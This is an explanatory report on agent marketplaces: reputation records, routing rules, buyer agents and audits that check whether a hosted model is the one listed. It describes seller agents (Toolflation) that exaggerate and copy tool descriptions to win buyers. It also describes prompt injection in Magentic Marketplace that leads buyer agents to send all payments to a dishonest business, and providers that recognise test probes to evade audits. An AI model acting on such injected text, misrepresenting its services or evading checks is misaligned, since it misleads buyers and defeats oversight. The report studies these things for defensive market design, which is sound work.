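When a benchmark fails this way, its leaders are separated by only a point or two. Suppose one translator's true accuracy is 98% and another's is 99%. Each would have to do about 1,100 tasks before the one-point gap exceeded the usual margin of error, and writing those tasks would cost about $275,000. With only 100 tasks, the order of the two is close to random, so a buyer would do better to treat them as tied and choose by price.

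Harder questions can separate the leaders again, but new scores aren't comparable with old ones unless some of the old questions stay in the test. Buyers can still use a saturated benchmark as a minimum standard, though they can't use it to identify the best provider among those that pass.

### A debugging record and an auditing job

Even if a score fairly measures the tasks in the test, the buyer's job may be a different kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) illustrates this with two software agents and a customer who needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. Agent A has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests. Agent B has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and human experts checked the audits.

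A single score favours A, since B's overall success rate is about 87% and its record is much shorter. Adding margins of error doesn't fix this, because A's 92% has a 95% interval of about 89–94%, while B's 85% on audits could reflect a true rate anywhere between 68% and 94%. But A's narrow interval comes from debugging, which involves repairing known faults, and the customer needs someone to find unknown ones.

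AgentReputation would keep a separate record, called a reputation card, for each kind of work. Each completed job would add an entry listing the agent, the task, the checking method and its strength, the result, the date, and any later dispute or penalty. For an audit job, the market would use only the audit cards and give more weight to recent jobs and stronger checks.

A check is stronger the more it reveals and the harder it is to manipulate. Chishti and colleagues rank automatic inspection of the code lowest, running tests on it higher, and adversarial review by experts highest. In their example, even if agent A's card listed ten audits, they would count for less than agent B's 30, because automated scanners checked A's audits and experts reviewed B's. The market could reject A, require a larger deposit, or give it a smaller audit under expert review so that it can build a record.

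The ranking puts expert review above automated testing but gives no relative weights, so a market can't calculate whether 30 expert reviews outweigh 300 automated ones. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest observing how well each method holds up when agents repeatedly optimise against it.

Separate cards also make it harder for newcomers to build a reputation. An agent with 100 jobs spread evenly over five kinds of work has only 20 on each card, and finer categories leave even fewer. The rule that debugging results don't count toward auditing may also be too strict, since both require reading code closely. A market could measure the correlation between the two among agents that do both, and give debugging results a small weight in the auditing score until an agent has enough audits.

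AgentReputation is a proposal that Chishti and colleagues haven't built or tested experimentally, and the two agents are invented. The case for separate records is still strong, because keeping them requires little more than labelling each job, and buyers can combine separate scores themselves but can't recover them from a combined score.

### Running a test that stays useful

A market that still wants the speed and low price of benchmarks could test providers as follows.

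1. Write a private pool for each kind of work, and replace part of it on a schedule. In a pool of 1,000 tasks, replacing 100 a month costs $25,000, or $25 a month for each of 1,000 providers. Retire a task early if scores on it suddenly rise.
2. Have somebody other than the author solve every task before it goes live, and try to pass it with deliberately wrong answers. Add a few impossible tasks.
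3. Run the product as customers will buy it, and publish the harness, the date and the version with the score. Whether customers later get the same version is a separate question, which the section on hosted models takes up.
4. Make providers declare how many times they have entered, and publish every result. Charge for each entry after the first. Since a provider can hide entries behind other identities, retest anyone who reaches a recommended rank and publish the second score.
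5. Review the transcripts of all passes on machines the market controls, and a random sample of the failures. Mark cheating as failure and publish how often it happened.
6. Show an interval with each score. A provider that gets 86 of 100 tasks right has a 95% interval of about 78–91%, so the market shouldn't rank it above one that got 84.
7. Give every score an expiry date. If a tenth of the pool changes each month, six months is a reasonable limit, because by then about half of the original tasks have gone. A new model or harness should end the score at once.

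The full procedure makes sense for $9 translations and expensive audits, but not for one-cent currency lookups. For those, the market can skip most of the list and just send a few lookups a day and compare the answers with a published exchange rate.

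## Choosing a provider for each request

Once a market has scores for its providers, it still has to decide which of them gets the next job. Many companies may run the same open model, and software called a router picks one of them for every request. Load balancing means spreading requests over several providers so that none gets more than it can handle. A typical router works in four steps:

1. It sets aside providers that are failing or can't do the job.
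2. It gives each remaining provider a weight based on price, speed or a score.
3. It sends the request to the provider with the highest weight, or picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
4. If that provider returns an error, it tries another.

The last step works well for failures the router can detect. If three providers each fail 2% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail on the same request 0.0008% of the time. But the router can't detect that a translation has reversed the meaning of clause 14, so it counts that translation as a success.

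### OpenRouter's old rule and its new one

OpenRouter sells access to models from many providers through one connection. In mid-2026, OpenRouter reported more than 60 providers and 100 trillion tokens a month. Its default rule was then simple enough to work out by hand. According to the documentation that OpenRouter had online in May, the router first set aside providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then chose among the cheapest of the rest at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price *p*:

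share of provider *i* = (1/*p*ᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/*p*ⱼ²)

The table applies this formula to three healthy providers and shows what happens if the most expensive one matches the lowest price.

| Provider | Price per million tokens | Share of requests | Share if C charges $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 73% | 44% |
| B | $2 | 18% | 11% |
| C | $3 | 8% | 44% |

Out of every 100 million tokens, C sells about 8 million at the old price, earning $24, and about 44 million at the new one, earning $44. Under this formula, a provider's revenue keeps rising as it cuts its price until it has half the traffic. Whether its profit also rises depends on its cost of running the model.

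Suppose an honest provider spends $0.90 per million tokens to run a model at full precision and charges $1. A rival spends $0.40 to run a compressed version and charges $0.60. The rival gets 74% of the requests. For every 100 million tokens the two sell in total, it makes a profit of $14.70 and the honest provider makes $2.65. The router uses only price and uptime, so it would split the requests this way even if the compressed version gave much worse answers.

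Cheaper service isn't always worse. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), OpenRouter's account of an earlier change to its routing, reports that compressing a model had no measurable effect by itself on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate software. Faults more often came from the software that turns the model's output into tool calls. Still, the quality of the same model varied a lot between providers, especially in the weeks after its release.

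In March 2026, OpenRouter began ranking the worst providers last for requests that use tools. The tool-call error rate fell from about 8% to around 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a customer-service benchmark rose from 69% to 74%. These are the company's own figures, and they compare the first two days under the new rule with the period before it, so some of the improvement may have come from providers fixing their own faults. Still, the size of the drop for the GLM models suggests that price-based routing had been sending many requests to bad providers.

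The inverse-square rule is no longer the default. OpenRouter's current documentation describes a comparison of what a good response would cost from each provider. It uses six measurements from recent traffic:

- the price actually paid, after discounts for reused text
- the speed of the output
- the wait before the output starts
- how often the provider turns requests away because it is full
- how often requests fail through the provider's fault
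- whether its tool calls are well formed

Providers close to the best share most of the traffic, and those far behind get a little so that the router can detect whether they improve. A provider with far more errors than its rivals gets no traffic until it recovers. OpenRouter doesn't publish the formula, so a provider can no longer calculate what it would gain from a price cut. Customers can still bypass the rule, for example by asking for the lowest price.

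The new rule is a clear improvement, but its only direct measure of quality is whether tool calls have the right form, and a well-formed call can still book the wrong flight. A router can miss large differences in quality, as with the legal translators. If the careful one charges $9 and is right 95% of the time, a correct translation costs $9 / 0.95 = $9.47. If the careless one charges $6 and is right 60% of the time, a correct translation costs $6 / 0.60 = $10, so the careful translator is the better buy. But because buyers notice only one error in ten, a router that relies on their complaints would estimate the costs at $9.05 and $6.25, and send the work to the careless one.

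### Comparing providers with each other

The March system compared each model's providers with one another instead of using a fixed quality standard. It found the median provider and the median distance from it, then moved outliers to the back. Suppose five providers have tool-call error rates of 1%, 1.2%, 1.5%, 2% and 9%. The median is 1.5%, and the median distance from it is 0.5 percentage points. The last provider is 7.5 points away, fifteen times the median distance, so it is a clear outlier.

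This method fails if most providers are bad. With error rates of 1%, 1.2%, 8%, 9% and 10%, the median is 8% and the typical distance is 2 points, so all three bad providers are within one typical distance of the median. In an open market, one principal could cause this by listing the same bad service under three names. A fixed maximum error rate, such as 3%, would exclude all three.

The March system also kept the old order, including price, among providers that weren't outliers. Oliva explains that OpenRouter used separate groups instead of a combined score because they were easier to understand and debug. That was a reasonable choice for removing faulty providers, but it meant that a provider gained nothing by being better than average and could cut its costs until it was almost an outlier.

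### One winner or several

If scores were perfect and capacity unlimited, the router should send every request to the best provider. Neither is true in practice. Suppose each of three translators can finish 100 jobs an hour, and 90 jobs arrive each hour at random times. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completion is

*T* = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If one translator receives all 90 jobs an hour, the average time to complete a job, including waiting, is 1 / (100 − 90) hours, or six minutes. If each of the three translators receives 30 jobs an hour, the average is 1 / (100 − 30) hours, or about 51 seconds. If arrivals rose to 100 an hour and all went to one translator, its queue would grow without limit while the other two sat idle.

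If a router sends all requests to the second-best provider when the best one slows down, the second slows down too. The first then looks fast again, and the router sends all the requests back. OpenRouter tries to avoid this by learning how many requests each provider can handle before it starts refusing them, and sending any beyond that to other providers.

Spreading requests lowers quality if the providers aren't equally good. If three translators are right 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, an equal split averages 82%. Dividing the work between the first two makes more sense. When two scores are too close to separate statistically, sharing the work also prevents one provider from getting all of it by luck.

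Sharing requests among providers leaves a market open to Sybil attacks, though. Two equally priced translators would each get half of the requests, but if one lists itself under ten names, it gets ten of the eleven shares, or about 91%. If a market can link each identity to the principal that controls it, it can give each principal one share to divide among its identities.

A decentralised network may not know which identities belong to the same operator. It can let each computer pass on requests that it can't handle, choosing the recipient at random in proportion to the credit each provider has staked. An operator who splits 100 credits among ten identities then has the same combined chance of selection as with one. But stake reflects how much credit a provider can afford to lock up, so a rich, careless provider would get more work than a poor, careful one. The method improves quality only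 if providers lose credit for bad work, which depends on someone detecting it.

### Newcomers and early leaders

A router that always picks the provider with the highest score can ignore a better one indefinitely. Suppose an established translator has been right on 160 of 200 checked jobs, or 80%, and a newcomer would be right on 95%. The newcomer has no score, so it gets no jobs and never earns a score. Even if the router tries every newcomer once, this one has a 5% chance of getting its first job wrong. Its score would then be zero, and the router would never try it again.

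Early leaders can also gain a cost advantage. A hosted model is cheaper to run when a new request repeats text the provider has already processed, and busy providers may see more repetition. OpenRouter's rule counts the resulting discount, which is fair to customers but could help busy providers attract more traffic.

The router therefore has to send some jobs to providers that don't yet look best. Thompson sampling is one way to decide how many. For each provider, the router counts the checked jobs that were right (*r*) and wrong (*w*). Before each new job, it draws a random guess at every provider's accuracy from the distribution Beta(*r* + 1, *w* + 1), then sends the job to the provider with the highest guess. The guess for a provider with no record is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, while guesses for a provider with 200 checked jobs stay close to the share it got right.

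The table shows how often the newcomer would get the next job against the translator with 160 right out of 200.

| Newcomer's checked jobs | Chance of getting the next job |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One wrong | 4% |
| One right | 36% |
| Five right | 74% |
| Ten right | 91% |
| Six right, four wrong | 6% |

With Thompson sampling, a good newcomer soon gets most of the work, while a bad one loses most of its share but never all of it, so an unlucky start doesn't exclude anyone for good. Commercial routers have begun to use the method. Dholakia (2026), in *Auto Router v2*, announced a router from the software company LiteLLM that uses it to choose within groups of models.

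Thompson sampling learns only from what the router counts as a right answer. If the router counts every job without a complaint as right, the careless translator would seem to be right 96% of the time and get plenty of work. A market has to pay for full checks on at least some jobs, and newcomers' jobs are the best to check because newcomers have such short records.

OpenRouter's March system was more cautious with new providers. It put them in a group behind those with a good record and ahead of the outliers until they had handled enough traffic to be judged. This protects customers, but when there are plenty of proven providers, a newcomer may get traffic only from retries and from customers who ask for it by name.

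### Living off the newcomer's allowance

Whitewashers can exploit any allowance for newcomers. In the example, one failed job cuts a new translator's chance of getting the next job from 20% to 4%. If registration is free, a careless translator can take a new identity after every failure and return to 20%. It would then keep at least a fifth of the market indefinitely, while an honest newcomer with the same accuracy would soon lose almost all of its work.

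A provider can also register many new identities at once. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each identity's quality and gives the job to the one with the highest estimate, so more identities mean more chances to win. Before any of them had a track record, ten new identities would together get 89% of the jobs, and forty would get over 99.9%.

An operator can limit how many requests fake identities receive by reserving a fixed share for all newcomers together, such as 5%. An honest newcomer would still have to share that 5% with the fake ones. If there were forty fake identities in a market with 1,000 jobs a day, the honest newcomer would get about one job a day, which is slow but enough to build a record.

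It also helps to start newcomers with a more pessimistic estimate. If past newcomers have been right about 60% of the time, the router can give each new one an imaginary record of five right and three wrong, which lowers the newcomer's chance of getting the first job from 20% to about 9%. This is the penalty on newcomers that Friedman and Resnick described, except that newcomers get fewer jobs instead of lower prices.

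The operator could also test each newcomer on jobs with known answers before any customer uses it. The operator should pay for these jobs only if the newcomer passes. If it paid regardless, the careless translator could spend $2 on each $9 test job, keep the $7 difference, and come back under another name. A deposit would discourage repeated entry more directly, and a later section works out how large it needs to be.

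### When the buyer is a language model

In many agent markets, the buyer's own agent reads the listings and chooses a provider. When a language model makes this choice, the order of the list or a sentence in a description may change the result, whereas a router follows a rule that its operator can inspect.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Customers and businesses both have agents. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The main experiments used up to 100 customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A complete order was worth twice the average price of the items, and an order that missed any item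 or feature was worth nothing.

The top agents came close to the best possible result when a perfect search gave them the three best matches. They did worse as the ordinary search tool returned more options. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was.

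All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. The paper's summary puts the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller for GPT-4.1, which accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. These rates don't show how much customers lost, since customers lose nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But if the preference also holds when later offers are better, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their work.

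The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, but a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third business listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses make false claims, such as invented awards, 50,000 satisfied customers, or food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions, which is called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. All of these models are old now, and the market had no ratings or past records that the agents could have used to check a claim.

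### What a sentence in a description is worth

A seller can influence an agent through a tool's description without lying or hiding instructions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave models a choice between identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description. The sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as the same tool with its original description.

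Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, put a price on such sentences. They showed a model two matching products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the results were:

| Added sentence | Extra price it offset |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% |
| A best-seller that over 10,000 customers chose | 12.9% |
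| The top seller, with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% |

These numbers don't carry over to other models. The expert recommendation was worth only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, which reacts strongly to price. Rewording the task also changed the percentages by several points. GPT-4o is an old model, so the table is better evidence that popularity claims can be worth money than of their current value.

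The popularity claims are especially relevant to reputation because sales counts are cheap to fake. Faking them costs nothing if sellers can write the number into their own descriptions. If the market displays a verified number of customers, our translator could open 10,000 accounts and buy a one-cent job from each, which would cost $175 at a 5% commission and the average x402 transaction fee of about 1.7 cents. If buyers reacted as GPT-4o did to the headphones, the translator could then charge about $1.16 more for a $9 translation and recover the money after 151 jobs.

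### Agents that write the listings

The most recent evidence comes from a market with real tools and newer models. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial tools for collecting Amazon data and ten for Instagram. They ran each tool on all 360 questions for its platform, such as a product's rating or sales rank, to find out which ones it could answer. Four of the Amazon tools couldn't answer any.

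Each tool then got a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each round. The agent had access to what its tool returned and how often buyers had chosen each rival, and its only assigned goal was to get chosen more often. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which received only the descriptions, in random order.

Under all five seller models, the descriptions eventually overstated what the tools delivered. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and buyers did about as well as before. Some of the new descriptions even helped buyers, since a list of what a tool returns is useful when it's mostly true.

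The sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further. About half of their claims had no basis in the sample output they had seen, and they copied the wording of their most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly alike. The share of buyers' questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, barely better than picking tools at random, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Because the buyers could not tell the tools apart, they picked the first one on the list 61–79% of the time.

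A preference for the first option can return even in newer models when the options are otherwise equal. In a real store, the order isn't random, and whoever sets it would control most of the sales. Toolflation didn't test whether buyers prefer the first seller to reply, so it can't show whether that preference has gone away.

The exaggeration also hurt good sellers. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool's share of buyers' choices fell by at least ten percentage points. The outcome could depend heavily on the buyer's model. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool ended with 90% of the choices in the market where Claude Code was the buyer, but 8% in a separate market where Codex was the buyer. If most buyers in a market use the same agent, its quirks could determine which providers survive.

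The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when a sentence was added telling them to claim only what their tools return. But in an open market, each seller writes its own agent's instructions and can leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms instead show, next to each tool's description, the platform's own records of what the tool returns.

### Showing reputation to an AI buyer

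Their experiment didn't test that recommendation. A good record may also not be enough if the buyer's agent doesn't use it. The AI buyers that Erlei and Meub studied chose mostly by price, even when they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. An operator should therefore leave as little of the choice of provider as possible to the model's judgment.

Before an agent chooses a provider, ordinary software can remove those without the required record, calculate the cost per correct job for the rest, and give the agent a short list. The Magentic results suggest that agents handle three options more easily than 100. For the translators, the list would show $9.47 and $10 per correct translation, so the agent wouldn't have to weigh price against accuracy itself.

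The market operator should put its measurements in separate fields that sellers can't edit, along with the number of checked jobs and a margin of error. The seller's text should come afterwards, labeled as unchecked. The operator should remove customer counts, awards and instructions to the buyer from that text, because a model may treat them as facts or commands.

A market can remove the advantage of replying first by collecting offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. For an expensive purchase, the agent can also compare two offers in both orders, as the automated judges in the previous section do, and take the cheaper one if its choice changes. Waiting makes less sense for a one-cent currency lookup, where a router with a fixed rule would work better than a language model.

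The operator also needs to test the display with the agents that its customers use. It can list a tool that fails most jobs, with a boastful description and an accurate record of its failures, beside a good tool with a plain description. If an agent chooses the bad tool in more than a few of 100 trials, the display isn't working for that agent. The operator should repeat the test whenever a popular agent changes its model, since the studies above found large differences between models that saw the same listings.

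## Checking that the model served is the model listed

The scores and routing rules described so far assume that a provider answers with the model it listed. But the buyer of a hosted model sees only the text that comes back, so the service can differ from the listing in several ways:

- The provider can serve another model, usually a smaller and cheaper one (model substitution).
- It can store the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. This lower precision cuts costs and slightly changes the answers.
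- It can shorten the context by dropping part of a long input. A translator working on a forty-page contract might then lose the definitions on page 2.
- Its software can mishandle tool calls even when the model is the right one.
- It can add hidden instructions before the buyer's message.
- It can serve the listed model until it has a good record, then switch.

### Fraud and misconfiguration

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) ranks provider behaviour from honest to hostile. At the honest end, a provider runs the listed model's weights on software that handles requests slightly differently. At the hostile end, a provider recognises test requests, answers them with the listed model and gives ordinary customers a cheaper one.

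Some faults that look like fraud are mistakes. A developer ran Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, on the serving program vLLM, and the model's tool calls often failed. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the failures to the chat template, which turns messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads. The fix was to use a copy of the model with an updated template.

Most tests can show that an endpoint (one model offered by one provider) differs from its listing, but not why. The operator should therefore report the difference to the provider, allow a few days for a fix and test again. Comparing results on published prompts with results on new ones, a method also used to detect leaked benchmark questions, can show whether the provider is recognising the tests.

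### What each method needs and shows

Only the first two methods in the table work without the provider's cooperation. The $10 is a rough estimate for 2,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each, at $1 per million tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a pass shows | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Ordinary access and a trusted copy of the model | Cents to about $1 per test | The tested answers resemble the listed model's | Recognising the tests, or swapping few requests |
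| Vendor test of tool calls | Ordinary access and the developer's prompts and results | About $10 | Tool calls resemble the developer's | Recognising the published prompts |
| Hashes of intermediate values | Records from the provider and a copy of the weights | A small fraction of the cost of generating the answer | The listed model processed this text | Letting a cheaper model write the text first |
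| Attested hardware | Special chips and published hashes of the weights | 3–15% lower output | Approved software and weights were running | Flaws in the chips, or answering from another machine |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the provider with each answer | Too high for large models | A specific model computed the answer | Little except the cost |

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

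An auditor can send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, but can't expect identical answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 questions. The answers never matched exactly, even with random word choice switched off.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a way to compare whole collections of answers. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character, then calculates

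distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the provider's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the provider. If an answer from the reference copy and one from the provider also match at 20 positions on average, the distance is zero. If they match at only 14, it is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To judge whether 12 could be chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 is larger than nearly all of these distances, the provider's answers probably come from a different distribution.

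Gao and colleagues used this test in the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. They collected about ten answers per prompt and compared them with answers from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, so that ordinary 16-bit serving would pass. Running one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint. Eleven endpoints failed, some of them as far from the reference as a different model would be. The test can't show whether the cause was compression, a setting or a substitution. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

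Lower precision and partial swaps are harder to detect. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical change, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that it was much worse at detecting 8-bit versions of smaller models. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Token probabilities reveal smaller changes, but the provider must supply them and the auditor must run its own copy of the weights.

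*DiFR* (2025) compared public providers of Llama 3.1 8B with four local copies, one at 16-bit precision and three compressed in different ways, to make changes in precision easier to interpret. Some providers diverged much more than others, though a different chat template could also cause a large divergence.

Newer tests are cheaper because they ask for very short answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask an endpoint to make five simple choices, such as a number or a colour, 50 times each. They then use a chi-squared test to compare the answer frequencies with those in a stored record of 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint. For the four models in their cost analysis, the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test made the right decision in over 99.5% of trials. In those trials, a substitute model gave either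 all of the answers or none of them. The correct model could also fail the test if its settings were changed, so a failure still doesn't prove substitution.

### Moonshot's tests for Kimi K2

Moonshot AI publishes a test of whether tool calls work at companies that host Kimi K2, which a colour-picking test can't show. The test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a company the official set of conversations, each with a list of tools the model may use. It then compares the company's tool calls, and the reason returned for ending each response, with those from Moonshot's own service.

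Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether a vendor's service calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's own and whether those calls have the right format. In the results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model from November 2025, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, all correctly formatted. A format check alone would not have revealed that Fireworks made 13% fewer calls. Moonshot's threshold for similarity is only 73%, presumably because the same model makes different choices from one run to the next.

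Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version that also tests image inputs and whole coding jobs. It includes competition mathematics because long answers can expose precision and memory faults that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot lets vendors run the tests before a model's release, helps the developers of serving software fix the faults, and plans to maintain a public leaderboard. This should help honest vendors, though Moonshot competes with the vendors it ranks. Buyers can repeat most of the tests, but the coding test isn't public.

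If a test's prompts are public and fixed, a dishonest vendor can pass it by sending those prompts to the genuine model and all other requests to a cheaper one. A market can avoid this by replacing the prompts regularly, as with benchmark questions.

### Two audits published in 2026

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. It found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, making 24 endpoints.

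One study used LLMmap, which sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints tested (46%), the closest match was not the listed model. In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 mismatches.

The 46% still overstates how often these resellers substituted a weaker model. Only six of the 11 endpoints matched one, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and one matched another version of the listed DeepSeek model.

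Even some of those six may be wrong. LLMmap matched the GPT-5 sold by two resellers to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but both resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly score so well, so LLMmap had probably detected something unusual but misidentified the model.

A model can also pass an identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect the resellers had limited or turned off the model's reasoning. Higher prices didn't predict better accuracy either, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

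*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) audited 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, which discloses the provider behind each endpoint. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", four times each. The audit cost $7.20, or about seven cents per endpoint.

The method works because models often agree on the most common answer but have their own habits when they depart from it. For every candidate model, Parikh adds up

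log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

over all the answers. Here *n* is how often the model gave that answer in earlier tests, *N* is how often it was asked the question, and *V* is the number of different answers seen from all models, plus one. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" to "Name a smell" six times out of eight, another never did, and *V* is 20. The formula gives "petrichor" a probability of 6.1 / 10 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 for the second. That single answer therefore makes the first model 61 times as likely relative to the second.

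Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched their listing. One of the other four listed Llama 4 Maverick but served Gemma 4. Its responses identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma 4's. Another appeared to serve Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off. The remaining two mismatches are unexplained. One of them was on the developer Mistral's own service, where substitution of a cheaper model seems unlikely.

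A buyer therefore has much more reason to worry about unofficial resellers than about the providers on OpenRouter. The two audits used different tests and models, so the 46% and 4% figures are only roughly comparable. *KBF* (2026) also tested real resellers and found mismatches mainly among expensive closed models, where a dishonest reseller saves the most by substituting a cheaper model.

Bills can reveal hidden instructions too, because providers usually charge for every token the model reads. Parikh found that 19 of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens for the same message than other providers of the same model. *AgentProv* (2026) instead calculates the expected count from the model's official template. It found an endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B that added 25 tokens to every message. Five other endpoints added a single token, which could easily be a formatting difference. Counting billed tokens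 misses any text the provider doesn't bill for. For example, Parikh found five models that could give the current date although no tokens had been billed for supplying it.

### How many probes expose a partial swap

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. Suppose it sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and a probe (a test request) exposes a swapped answer half the time. Each probe then has a 0.10 × 0.5 = 5% chance of exposing the provider. The chance that *n* probes all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 4.6% for 60 probes.

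The required number is approximately

*n* = ln(1 / acceptable chance of a miss) / (share swapped × chance that a probe exposes a swap).

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also finds that greater certainty takes relatively few extra probes, but detecting a swap rate one-tenth as large takes about ten times as many. The table gives exact numbers for probes that expose half of the swapped answers.

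| Share of requests swapped | Probes for a 95% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 7 |
| 50% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 598 | 919 |

Swapping fewer requests also saves the provider less. In the earlier routing example, where compression saved $0.50 per million tokens, swapping 10% of requests would save an average of only $0.05 per million.

The calculation assumes that the provider chooses which requests to swap at random, and that the genuine model never gives a suspicious answer. If the genuine model gave suspicious answers to 1% of probes, an honest provider would have a 45% chance of at least one in 60 probes. The auditor could instead send 130 probes and flag only providers with four or more suspicious answers. This would still catch the 10% swap about 95% of the time and would wrongly flag about 4% of honest providers.

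The auditor can also estimate the share swapped:

share = (suspicious share − false-alarm rate) / (chance that a probe exposes a swap − false-alarm rate).

If eight of 130 answers were suspicious, the estimate would be (0.062 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 10%. With so few suspicious answers, the true share could easily be half or twice that.

The other assumption is that probes look like ordinary requests. If the provider recognised half of them and answered those with the listed model, 60 probes would expose it 78% of the time instead of 95%. If it recognised all of them, no number of probes would expose it. A translation provider could easily notice 250 requests to pick a colour or a number. The market would do better to send realistic contract clauses from ordinary customer accounts at irregular times, even though they cost more and may expose fewer swaps.

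### Evidence from the provider's own machines

A provider that wants to prove its honesty can supply records that a buyer couldn't get from the answers alone.

Under *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a hash of some of the intermediate numbers a model calculates while generating text. The hash takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token translation. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the results with the hash, allowing for small differences between chips. In TOPLOC's experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

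*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model with help from strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to check the results. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can process finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. The project could also check a random sample of the work, reward valid results and penalise invalid ones. Since the computers' owners didn't know which results it would check, they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

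That speed also creates a loophole. A provider could let a cheaper model write the answer, then run the finished text through the listed model to produce a valid hash. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked how the computers had chosen each token. Both checks require the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use them on closed models.

Attested hardware works for closed models too. The chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the software and weights it loaded. The buyer compares that statement with hashes the developer published. In Cai and colleagues' test with a small model on one graphics chip, the protection reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once.

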